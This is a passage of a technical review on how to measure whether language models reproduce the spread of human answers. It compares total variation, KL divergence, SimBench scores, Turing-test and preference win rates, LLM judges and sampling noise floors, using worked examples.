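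For methods based on RoBERTa, a small language model, the correlation with the lawyers' ranking was 0.80 for soft F1, 0.79 for ordinary F1 and 0.67 for the Jensen–Shannon measure. For methods based on the larger LLaMA 3, the correlations were 0.34 for soft F1, 0.00 for ordinary F1 and 0.54 for Jensen–Shannon, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that experts' judgements favour soft accuracy over the alternatives, and Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the Jensen–Shannon measure.

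### A score relative to a uniform guess

A TV of 0.20 is hard to interpret on its own, because a uniform guess would do better than that on some questions and much worse on others. *SimBench*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore measures how much better a model does than a uniform guess U:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A perfect model scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. On the worked item, the tail-dropping and order-swapping models both score 31, and the mode-only model scores −108.

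The formula fails if people's answers are uniform, because it divides by zero. The benchmark avoids this by dividing by the average TV of a uniform guess over the whole dataset. As a result, the same TV gives a lower score on datasets where people's answers are closer to uniform. A TV of 0.20 gives a score of 50 if the uniform guess has an average TV of 0.40, but −100 if that average is 0.10.

The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices, personality tests and ratings of jokes. It tested 45 models on 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. It took percentages from the written answers of instruction-tuned models and used token probabilities for base models.

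Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest, at 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.52. Claude's average TV was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform guess. Computing the score from these two averages would give 45. The official score is lower because the benchmark divides within each dataset before averaging.

The *SimBench* score compares the model's distance from people's answers with the uniform guess's distance from them. It doesn't use the distance between the model and the uniform guess. *SimBench* interprets the best model's score of 40.80 as meaning that its predictions are still closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers, but that doesn't follow from the score. On the worked item, the tail-dropping model scores only 31, but its TV distance is 0.15 from the human distribution and 0.33 from the uniform one.

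Ten models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, scored below zero, and the worst scored −21.36. A model can contain some information about people's answers and still get a negative score. For example, the mode-only model always gives the most common answer but scores far below zero because it is overconfident.

Larger models generally did better. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15, 16.56 and 28.40 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Most of the leading models did much better on opinion surveys than on questions about conspiracy beliefs, manipulative attitudes or humour, where they often scored below zero. They were also slightly worse at predicting the responses of specific groups than those of general populations, especially for groups defined by religious practice. This drop would probably be smaller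 on typical questions, since the benchmark uses questions selected for large differences between groups.

### Instruction tuning on consensus and divided questions

*SimBench* compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement increased and disappeared when the entropy of the human answers reached about 80% of its maximum, beyond which tuning lowered the score. The correlation between entropy and the gain was −0.94. The worked item has 89% of the maximum entropy, so it would be among the questions where tuning lowers the score.

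*SimBench* explains this with the two directions of KL divergence. Base models learn to predict human text by minimising KL(P||Q), which penalises them for missing anything that people write. Much of the later training instead rewards preferred responses, which resembles minimising KL(Q||P) and lets a model concentrate on one good answer. In the paper's statistical analysis, the narrower answers produced by tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points, while tuning's other effects, probably including better instruction-following, raised it by 6.46.

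Part of the pattern would appear even if tuning changed only how concentrated a model's answers are. Suppose one model always predicts 50/50 on yes/no questions, and another always predicts 90/10 in the right direction. If people split 95/5, the models' TVs are 0.45 and 0.05. If people split 55/45, the TVs are 0.05 and 0.35. The flatter model does better on the divided question even though it makes the same prediction for every question, so good scores on divided questions are weak evidence that base models have learned how people disagree.

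There is good evidence that tuning concentrates answers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how 15 pairs of base and tuned models choose a number from a list of 30. Tuning moved the distribution further from uniform in every pair. TV from uniform rose from 0.145 to 0.260 for the least affected pair and from 0.135 to 0.966 for the most affected, a version of Gemma 3. The highest possible value is 0.967, so the tuned Gemma almost always chose the same number. The study did not measure the models' distance from people, who also have favourite numbers.

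The comparison in *SimBench* also mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the method, because only the tuned models stated percentages. When Grief-Albert and colleagues used the same methods for base and tuned models, which kind did better depended on the method. The finding that tuning hurts on divided questions may therefore apply only to the set-ups tested, and may not hold when base and tuned models both state percentages.

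### Results for newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and later studies use other questions, but some of their results can be converted to a similar scale. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average TV of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess, which corresponds to a score of about 48. This doesn't establish that models have improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the study's 59 questions all came from one economic survey, and the best models in *SimBench* scored about 60 on OpinionQA.

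Bang and colleagues tested much newer models, partly on questions from *SimBench*, but measured squared error instead of TV. On the older surveys, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a poll of 23 people. GPT-6 Astra matched a poll of 21, and a uniform guess matched a poll of 4. A poll's squared error is inversely proportional to its size, so Claude Fable 5.2's squared error was about a sixth of the uniform guess's, and its typical error was about 40% as large. If its TV were also about 40% of the uniform guess's, its score would be around 60. This conversion is rough, and these were all survey questions, the kind on which models do best.

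Some of that accuracy may come from memorised survey results. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a poll of 345 people, while on the other six survey programmes it was as accurate as polls of 13 to 79 people. Bang and colleagues' 250 newer poll questions avoid this problem because the polls took place after the models were trained.

A uniform guess is also an easy baseline to beat. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) instead compares its system with a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held out for testing, the AI system's TV was 0.0449 and the statistical model's was 0.0509. If the statistical model's TV were the zero point, the AI system would score only 12, even though its TV is far lower than the others in this section.

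### The distortion with few annotators

Researchers never observe the true human distribution, only the answers of the people they asked. With few annotators, the prediction with the lowest expected TV from those answers can differ from the true distribution.

On a yes/no question, TV is the absolute difference between the observed share of "yes" and the predicted share. Raising the prediction slightly moves it closer to every possible observed share above it and further from every one below it. This lowers the expected TV if the observed share is more likely to be above the prediction than below it. The best-scoring prediction is therefore the median of the shares that researchers might observe, not the mean.

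Suppose 30% of people would say "yes" and researchers ask five raters. The chance that none of them says "yes" is 17%, and the chance that exactly one does is 36%. Together these exceed 50%, so the median observed share is 0.2. A model that predicts 0.2 has an expected TV of 0.167, while one that predicts the true share of 0.3 has an expected TV of 0.173. With a single rater, the observed share is 0 in 70% of cases, so a model gets its best expected score by predicting 0, which means always giving the most common answer.

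The same thing happens on the worked item. The table shows each prediction's TV from the true shares, and its expected TV from the answers of five raters and of one rater.

| Prediction | True shares | Five raters | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0 | 0.244 | 0.585 |
| A 0.60, B 0.20, C 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.234 | 0.580 |
| Tail-dropping | 0.15 | 0.251 | 0.550 |
| Order-swapping | 0.15 | 0.278 | 0.623 |
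| Uniform | 0.217 | 0.325 | 0.667 |
| Mode-only | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

With five raters, a prediction that wrongly makes B and C equally common scores better than the perfect model, whose score of 0.244 is due entirely to the small sample. The tail-dropping model scores almost as well as the perfect one, although it never gives C. With one rater, the mode-only model scores best by a wide margin, because the expected TV is then exactly 1 minus the agreement rate, which is best for a model that always gives the most common answer.

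Adding more questions makes the average scores more precise but doesn't stop a wrong prediction from scoring best. Adding raters does help, though rare answers need many of them. On a yes/no question with ten raters, predicting zero scores best for any answer with a true share below about 6.7%, because usually none of the ten raters chose it.

This matters for many existing datasets. Most datasets in language research have only three to five annotations per item, according to *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024). Two of the datasets in *SimBench* accept groups of as few as ten people, although most require at least 100 or 300. The Manhattan distance used in the 2025 disagreement competition has the same flaw.

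The distortion may also affect models that developers train to minimise TV. Kurniawan and colleagues trained models on soft measures, including soft accuracy. Two simpler methods that used log loss on the annotators' labels did as well or better in 23 of 26 comparisons, even on the measure that the soft-measure training was designed to optimise. On a hate-speech dataset with six annotators per item, one model trained on soft accuracy predicted zero for every test item. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech in the data. Rarity could have this effect because a model that can't tell the items apart minimises TV by always predicting the median share, which is zero if most items have no annotator who chose "hate speech".

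Squared error, which Bang and colleagues use, doesn't have this problem. Its expected value is lowest when a model predicts the mean of the possible observed shares, which equals the true share when raters are chosen at random. On the worked item with a single rater, the perfect model's expected squared error is 0.585, compared with 0.62 for the tail-dropping model, 0.63 for the order-swapping model and 0.90 for the mode-only model.

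## Measuring with win rates

The Turing-test win rate needs only P and Q, while the preference win rate needs judges to compare two systems' outputs. Both can favour a model that always gives the most popular answer, so a high win rate is poor evidence that a model reproduces the spread of human answers.

### Calculating the Turing-test win rate

Draw one answer from the model and one from a random person, and check which of the two is more common among people. If p_k is the share of people who give answer k, and q_k is the model's probability for it, the chance that the model wins is

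W = Σ q_k p_l, summed over all pairs of answers with p_k > p_l

On the worked item, A beats B and C, and B beats C. The tail-dropping model therefore wins with probability 0.60 × (0.30 + 0.15) + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.33.

This formula ignores ties. Two answers tie if they are equally common, which on the worked item only happens when they are the same answer, so the chance of a tie here is the agreement rate. Counting each tie as half a win gives a second version of the score:

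| Who gives the answer | Wins | Ties | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode-only model | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| Tail-dropping model | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.555 |
| Another random person | 0.2925 | 0.415 | 0.5 |
| Order-swapping model | 0.2475 | 0.3775 | 0.436 |
| Uniform model | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.367 |

If ties count as half, a random person always scores 0.5 against another random person, because neither has an advantage. If ties count for nothing, a random person scores 0.2925 here, and this baseline differs from question to question. A reader who saw only the tail-dropping model's 0.33 might think it usually loses, although it beats the human baseline.

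Ignoring ties also affects averages over many questions. Suppose 95% of people give one answer to a question and 5% give another. If only wins count, a model that always gives the common answer scores 0.05, and one that always gives the rare answer scores 0. If ties count as half a win, they score 0.525 and 0.025. Counting only wins therefore gives very little weight to questions on which people nearly all agree, although these are the questions where an unusual answer is easiest to recognize.

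### Why the mode always wins

Each answer has a fixed score that doesn't depend on the model. With ties as half, it is the share of people whose answers are less common, plus half the share whose answers are equally common. On the worked item, A scores 0.45 + 0.275 = 0.725, B scores 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and C scores 0.075. A model's win rate is the average of these scores, weighted by its own probabilities:

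Win rate = 0.725 q_A + 0.30 q_B + 0.075 q_C

No model can score higher than one that always gives the most common answer (the mode), because a model's win rate is the average score of its answers and the mode has the highest score. If a share m of people give the mode and no other answer is as common, the maximum win rate is 1 − m/2, or 1 − m if only wins count.

Even if the target is the human baseline instead of the maximum win rate, a model can reach it without matching the human distribution. A model that answers A 65.4% of the time, C 34.6% of the time and never B has a win rate of 0.5, the same as a randomly chosen person. Its TV is 0.30, twice that of the order-swapping model.

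The score also jumps when two almost equally common answers swap ranks. If people split 51/49, a model that always gives the first answer has a win rate of 0.745. If they split 49/51, the same model has a win rate of 0.245, while its TV only rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Win rates therefore tend to have wider error bars than measures of distance.

### ChatGPT in economic games

Mei and colleagues introduced this measure, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their study in 2024 as *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. The human choices came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played the games on a teaching platform. For each role in each game, the researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of choices and checked which of the two was more common among people. They also matched people against other people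 as a baseline. The averages over eight roles were:

| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% | 57% |
| Another random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| ChatGPT-3 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% | 42% |

Mei and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans on this test. This is partly because it sometimes behaved like the mode-only model. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. ChatGPT-4 always offered half, the most common human offer. It won 66.1% of its comparisons, tied 33.9% and never lost. But the ties imply that only about a third of people offered half, so its TV from the human distribution was about 0.66.

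The prisoner's dilemma had the opposite result. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and 54.9% of people defected in the first round. ChatGPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time and won 3.8% of its comparisons. A model that always defected would have won 45.1% and never lost. Yet both models are about equally far from the human distribution, with TVs of 0.47 and 0.45. When people split fairly evenly between two choices, the win rate mostly reflects whether a model picks the more common one.

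The mode does so well because the test judges each answer using only the human distribution. Mei and colleagues discuss an alternative that also uses the model's distribution, but they consider it further from Turing's idea because the interrogator would have to know how the AI behaves. They say that a model that always gave the mode would always lose this version, though it would tie whenever the person also gave the mode. On the worked item, its win rate would fall from 0.725 to 0.275.

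A follow-up paper, *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), ran the same games with chatbots from five companies, collecting 50 answers per game from each. It added Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate of the five main models, at 46.4% compared with 39.5% for people. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest, at 29.9%. But the two models' average Wasserstein distances from people were almost identical, at 22.28 and 22.24.

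When Xie and colleagues included smaller and older versions, a GPT-3.5 Turbo model from June 2023 came closest to people, probably because its choices were more varied. They describe the Turing test as useful for checking whether an AI acts like a single human player, but limited for checking whether it represents a population.

### Decision models against language models

Saxena and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that win rates and distributional measures can give conflicting results. Their November 2026 study compares ten decision models, which return a probability for every listed option, with eight language models. The main tests use Jev, Perplexity, Mammoth and D1 Ultra, the four decision models with the highest scores on a general decision-making benchmark. They calculated exact win rates using the win-only formula.

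In the spending survey, the models received the demographic details of 1,000 real households and predicted what each household would do with 10% more or 10% less income. In the economic games, the models took seven roles from Mei and colleagues' study. The researchers ran each game 50 times per model and grouped the numerical answers into ten ranges. Some models had more than one setting or answer format, so there were 36 pairwise comparisons in the survey and 80 in the games. The table counts the results that were significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple tests.

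| Setting | Measure | Decision model better | Language model better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending survey | KL divergence | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending survey | Win rate | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| Economic games | Wasserstein distance | 79 | 0 | 1 |
| Economic games | KL divergence | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic games | Win rate | 0 | 80 | 0 |

In the survey, GPT-6 Sol's win rate was 5.8 to 11.3 percentage points higher than those of the four decision models, but its KL divergence was about 1.9 bits, nearly three times the 0.66 bits of a uniform guess. It probably picked common answers and left out many others.

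The KL results exaggerate the difference because a language model that gives one answer per household can easily miss an option entirely. Saxena and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each set of answers, which gave any missing option a probability of about 0.14%. If 20% of people chose that option, missing it would add about 1.4 bits to the KL divergence. The survey comparison uses no other distributional measure, and TV would have been a useful check.

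Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence favours decision models in the games for this reason. But Wasserstein distance needs no smoothing and gave nearly the same result, so missing answers can't be the whole explanation. The language models' win rates were 5.3 to 29.1 percentage points higher than the decision models', and several were higher than the human baseline.

The games are weaker evidence that decision models predict people well. Each of the four models answered in two formats, and three of the eight combinations had a significantly larger Wasserstein distance from human choices than a uniform guess did. The other five beat the uniform guess by at most 2.4% of the range of possible answers. Human choices in some games were close to uniform, so a model could score fairly well just by spreading its answers out.

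The two measures sometimes agree. In the games, the language model with the highest win rate, the small Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning mode on, also had the smallest Wasserstein distance. A model can improve on both measures by getting better at predicting which answers are common.

A third experiment by Saxena and colleagues did not use win rates, but it illustrates the same problem. Real job applicants had chosen between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job changed gradually, whereas language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. If a model always switched at the point where the majority did, it would have the highest possible win rate at every wage, but an economist could not use it to estimate how many applicants a small pay rise would attract.

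### What a preference win rate of 50% can mean

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, uses the preference win rate in a typical way. Specially trained annotators compared the model's answers with those of other models without knowing which model wrote which. They judged accuracy, style and how well each answer followed instructions.

For two systems with distributions Q and R, the win rate of Q is

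Preference win rate = Σ Q(y) R(z) Pr(y preferred to z)

The sum runs over all pairs of outputs y and z, and Pr is the share of judges who prefer y to z. Two identical outputs count as half a win each.

This share averages the judges' preferences, so it can hide disagreement among them. If half of the judges prefer system X 90% of the time and the other half prefer it 10% of the time, the average is 50%, the same as if every judge were indifferent. But unlike indifferent judges, nearly everyone in this divided group would benefit from being able to choose between the two systems. A win rate of 50% could also mean that both systems are equally bad.

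Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two AI models and vote for one. It combines the votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score and predicts the winner between two AI models from the difference between their scores. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* says this approach implicitly assumes that all the votes come from one average person.

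 In the view of *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), tastes can differ so much that no single measure of quality explains a society's preferences.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. They counted ties as half a win and left out "both bad" votes. The gaps between models were much larger when votes were grouped by language than in the overall ranking. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last among voters who used Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so chance probably explains part of these gaps. But the gaps were much smaller in random groups of votes, which suggests that language matters.

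Two of the paper's other numbers are less convincing. Moondra and colleagues report in the introduction that opposing votes on the same pair of models cancelled out 72% of decisive votes. About 72% would also cancel out if every voter had a 64% chance of preferring the better model, so this could happen without opposing camps of voters. The researchers also say that a 50-point gap between the first and fiftieth models gives the first a 53% chance of winning. On their scale, where 400 points means odds of ten to one, the chance is 57%.

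*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines votes from the same platform in its four most common languages: English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. For some pairs of models, the preferred model also depended on the language. Arena's votes are anonymous, so neither study could compare other groups, such as older and younger voters. Reporting a win rate for each group would reveal any disagreements between them, if researchers know which group each judge belongs to.

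### Preferred answers and matched distributions

Even with only two answers and no camps to uncover, a preference win rate can penalise a model for matching people. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y. One model always answers X, and another answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, which matches people's first choices exactly. When both models answer X, each gets half a win. When the second model answers Y, 60% of judges prefer the first. The first model's win rate is therefore

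0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.54

When people split 60/40 between two answers, a model that always gives the majority answer wins 54% of the time against a model that matches the split exactly. The TV between the two models is 0.40, so models with similar win rates can have very different distributions. With two answers, the majority-answer model's win rate against an exact match is never more than 6.25 percentage points above 50%. It reaches that maximum when people split 75/25.

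The human shares in the worked item only cover people's first choices, so we also assume that judges prefer their own answer to any other and choose at random if neither output matches it. A model's win rate against a perfect match is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the two agreement rates. This gives 0.568 for the mode-only model, 0.518 for the tail-dropping model, 0.481 for the order-swapping model and 0.459 for the uniform model. The ranking is the same as for the Turing-test win rate.

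People often prefer answers that they wouldn't give themselves. They may want an assistant to be patient and thorough, although their own answers to the same question would be short and informal. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies how this difference affects models trained on human preferences.

Such training typically gives each answer a reward for being preferred and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

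starting probability × exp(λ × reward)

Here λ sets the strength of the preference. Suppose a model starts with the human distribution on the worked item, and A has a reward of 1 while B and C have 0. The results for different strengths are:

| λ | A | B | C | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.123 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.115 |
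| 2 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.407 |

Yuan and colleagues prove that KL divergence always rises as λ moves away from zero in either direction, unless all the answers people give have the same reward. This is unsurprising, since giving some answers extra weight changes their shares. Preferences could correct a model that doesn't match people to begin with, but only if each answer's reward exactly reflected how much the model underestimates its share.

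To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained three models on human-written answers and used them to score how human-like an answer was. Human answers scored higher than a chatbot's in almost every case. But in three datasets, the scores predicted people's preferences only weakly, and at or below chance when the answers had similar lengths. So people in these datasets did not consistently prefer the more human-like answer.

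Yuan and colleagues also trained two models with seven or eight billion parameters on answers that Reddit and Stack Exchange users had written and voted on. Giving popular answers more weight made the models worse at predicting new human answers than giving all answers equal weight. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning weights at random had the same effect, so the loss came from the unequal weighting rather than from people's particular preferences. The models are small and these users aren't a representative population, but the mathematical result doesn't depend on model size or population.

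Strong optimisation can make this worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on a few highly rewarded outputs and amplifies majority views. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a different training method, in which two copies of a model compete for the higher preference win rate. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, the best strategy is to give only that answer, however small the majorities are.

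If no answer beats all the others, the best strategy is a mixture, but it generally doesn't match the distribution of people's first choices. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The best mixture is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, because no answer beats it more than half the time. People's first choices are 40% A, 35% B and 25% C. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable transformation of the win rates guarantees that the best strategy will match a chosen distribution.

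### The argument for judging models by win rate

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that win rate is the only sound way to evaluate a model using preference data alone. Such data contain prompts, pairs of answers and a record of which answer people preferred in each pair.

The first is preference consistency. When there is only one prompt, and the model always gives one answer while its opponent always gives another, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. The second is prevalence consistency, which requires the score to weight answers by how often the model gives them. If a model behaves like one system 60% of the time and like another 40% of the time, its score must be 60% of the first system's score plus 40% of the second's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

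Any model or opponent is a mixture of models that each give a single answer. The second requirement therefore makes the overall score an average over comparisons between single answers. The first requires the score for each comparison to be an increasing function, h, of the probability that people prefer the model's answer. The average of h is a win rate, or a stretched version of one if h isn't a straight line.

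The proof is sound, but its second requirement, prevalence consistency, rules out every measure of how well a model's distribution matches people's. On the worked item, a perfect model is a mixture of three models, one that always answers A, one that always answers B and one that always answers C, weighted by the human proportions. Those three models have TVs of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.85, and their weighted average is 0.585. Prevalence consistency would require the perfect model to score 0.585, but its TV is 0. Matching a distribution depends on all of a model's answers together, so an average of scores for separate answers can't measure it.

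Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what preference data can support, and those data don't contain P. If the goal is to give people answers they prefer, their argument is a good reply to the objection that win rate ignores the spread of human answers. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter wants a good letter, regardless of what a random sample of people would write. The argument doesn't apply if the goal is to estimate how a population would answer a survey.

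Even for an assistant, the result depends on the opponent. In the example with three rankings, C is the best response to a model that always answers A, but A is the best response to one that always answers B. Zhang and Ranganath show that this problem disappears under the Bradley–Terry model, in which one answer does best against every opponent. That model excludes cycles like this one. It also requires that if 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, about 78% prefer A to C. Real preferences may not fit the model.

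The function h can't reveal opposing camps either, because it only receives the combined preference. Two equal-sized camps with preferences of 90% and 10% give it the same 50% as a population of indifferent people. Treating each group's prompts as separate would avoid this, but researchers would have to know the groups in advance.

### Automated judges

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so many developers use language models as judges. This adds another source of error, because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers.

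In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. On 28% of the tasks, more than 20% of verdicts did. The two judges reached the same majority verdict only 76% of the time, and rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

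The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so these rates are probably higher than usual. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of tasks, but the description of the experiment is unclear. Yagubyan writes that the order varied at random between trials, but also treats "answer A" as the one shown first. If A is a fixed answer, the 72% could reflect a preference for the model that wrote it.

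A common precaution is to fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely verdict every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by having four judges on Google's cloud platform evaluate ten models, repeating each comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed 4.9% of the time. Among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects that the variation comes from how cloud services process many requests together, but did not test this.

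Random changes like these have a limited effect on a win rate. If a judge reverses a share f of its verdicts at random, a true win rate w becomes w + f(1 − 2w), which is closer to 50%. If the true win rate is 60%, reversing 5% of verdicts lowers the measured rate to 59%, and reversing 13.6% lowers it to about 57%. The same system still wins in both cases, apart from sampling error. In Ayyagari's tests, Gemini's top groups of models were the same in all ten runs, although some adjacent models lower in the ranking changed places. The less stable Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

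Disagreement between judges is a more serious problem, because rerunning the same judge can't remove it. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Sonnet judges ranked about 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders. Ayyagari also checked 15 results expected from earlier rankings and model generations, such as a newer model beating an older one. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in every run, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them. A length limit had cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, which may have contributed to the disagreement. All the judges in both studies are older than the leading models of late 2026, so current judges may be more stable.

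A perfectly stable judge could still misrepresent people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied cases where annotators disagreed about which of two answers was better. Most of the disagreements came from unclear tasks or differences in taste, such as how long or detailed an answer should be, rather than careless mistakes. The paper also found that standard methods of using language models as judges don't account for these differences.

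Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, 60% of people prefer system X. Human judges would give X a win rate of about 60%, but an automated judge that always predicted the majority's preference would give it 100%. Repeated runs of the automated judge would all give 100%, which would make the result look more reliable without bringing it any closer to people's preferences.

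## Allowing for sampling error and setting baselines

Even a perfect model has an expected TV above zero, because the human distribution comes from a limited sample. On the worked item, its expected TV is about 0.24 against five people's answers and about 0.05 against 100 people's. These expected scores are noise floors. To interpret a model's score, readers need to know the noise floor and how well some simple alternatives would do.

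### The noise floor for total variation distance

If a share p of the population would choose an answer, the share among n random respondents varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For large n, this variation is close to a normal distribution, in which the average distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations. TV is half the sum of these distances, so a perfect model's score is

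Expected TV ≈ ½ Σ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn)) ≈ (0.40/√n) Σ √(p(1 − p))

For the worked item, the three values of √(p(1 − p)) are 0.497, 0.458 and 0.357, which add up to 1.313. The expected TV from sampling error alone is therefore about 0.524/√n, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. It is about 0.052 with 100 respondents and 0.234 with five.

A formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre, restated in *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift* (2026), gives the exact figure. If X people choose an answer, the average distance between X and its expected value is

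E|X − np| = 2k(1 − p) Pr(X = k)

where k is np rounded up. With five respondents, the expected number of As is 2.75, so k is 3. The chance of exactly three As is 0.337, and the average distance is 2 × 3 × 0.45 × 0.337, or 0.910 people. The figures for B and C are 0.864 and 0.666. Dividing the total by five turns people into shares, and halving it gives a TV of 0.244. The approximation was only 4% too low.

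The approximation is much worse for rare answers. If 1% of people would choose an answer and five people respond, it gives an average error of 0.036 in that answer's share, nearly double the true value of 0.019.

Researchers who don't yet know P can use an upper limit on the expected TV that depends only on the number of answers, K, and the number of respondents, n. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) shows that the absolute differences between the sample proportions and P add up to at most √(K/n) on average, so the expected TV is at most half of that. For three answers and 100 respondents, the limit is 0.087.

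The floor is higher when Q also comes from a sample or when the survey is weighted, both of which are common. If Q comes from m answers, 1/√n becomes √(1/n + 1/m). With 100 people and 30 draws from the model, the floor on the worked item is 0.109. In the earlier weighted example, 50 of 200 respondents were under 40 but counted for half of the result. That survey is roughly as noisy as an unweighted one with 150 people. The 150 is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, where the weights sum to 1.

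The floor matters most for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models with groups of as few as 20 respondents in 15 Pew surveys. They note that one major survey contains only about 30 Black Republicans. On a question like the worked item, a perfect simulation of 30 people's answers would have an expected TV of about 0.10. The average real difference between a racial group and the whole population was smaller, at 0.080. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that failing to correct for this noise produced spurious results.

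Subtracting the floor from a model's TV doesn't correct for sampling error. The tail-dropping model has a true TV of 0.15, and its expected score against 100 respondents is about 0.154. Subtracting the floor of 0.052 would lower that to about 0.102, making the model look much better than it is. Random errors in either direction raise a perfect model's TV, but they often cancel out when a model's probability is already far from the true share.

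### The noise floor for KL divergence

When the observed shares p̂ are close to the true shares p, the KL divergence of a perfect model is approximately

½ Σ (p̂ − p)² / p

The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/n. Substituting this gives ½ Σ (1 − p)/n, and because the shares add up to 1,

Expected KL ≈ (K − 1) / (2n)

For the worked item, this is 0.01 with 100 respondents and 0.2 with five. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) shows that 2n times the divergence approaches a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has a mean of K − 1, which gives the same formula.

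The exact value with five respondents is 0.238, so the approximation is 16% too low. This floor is a perfect model's expected KL divergence, which equals the entropy of the population's answers minus the average entropy of the sample's answers (0.975 minus 0.737 on the worked item). It arises because small samples make people's answers look less varied than they are, so a model with the right amount of variety looks too varied.

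For any fixed model, the expected KL score is its true KL divergence plus this same amount. With five respondents, the order-swapping model's 0.054 becomes 0.292 and the uniform model's 0.124 becomes 0.362. Subtracting the floor therefore works for KL divergence, but only if researchers haven't smoothed P. It doesn't work for TV.

The approximation fails badly when there are many possible answers and few people. If five travellers chose between the 300 airports in the earlier example, the approximation would give a floor of 29.9 nats. Mardia and colleagues cite an upper limit of ln(1 + (K − 1)/n), which holds for every sample size and is only 4.1 nats here.

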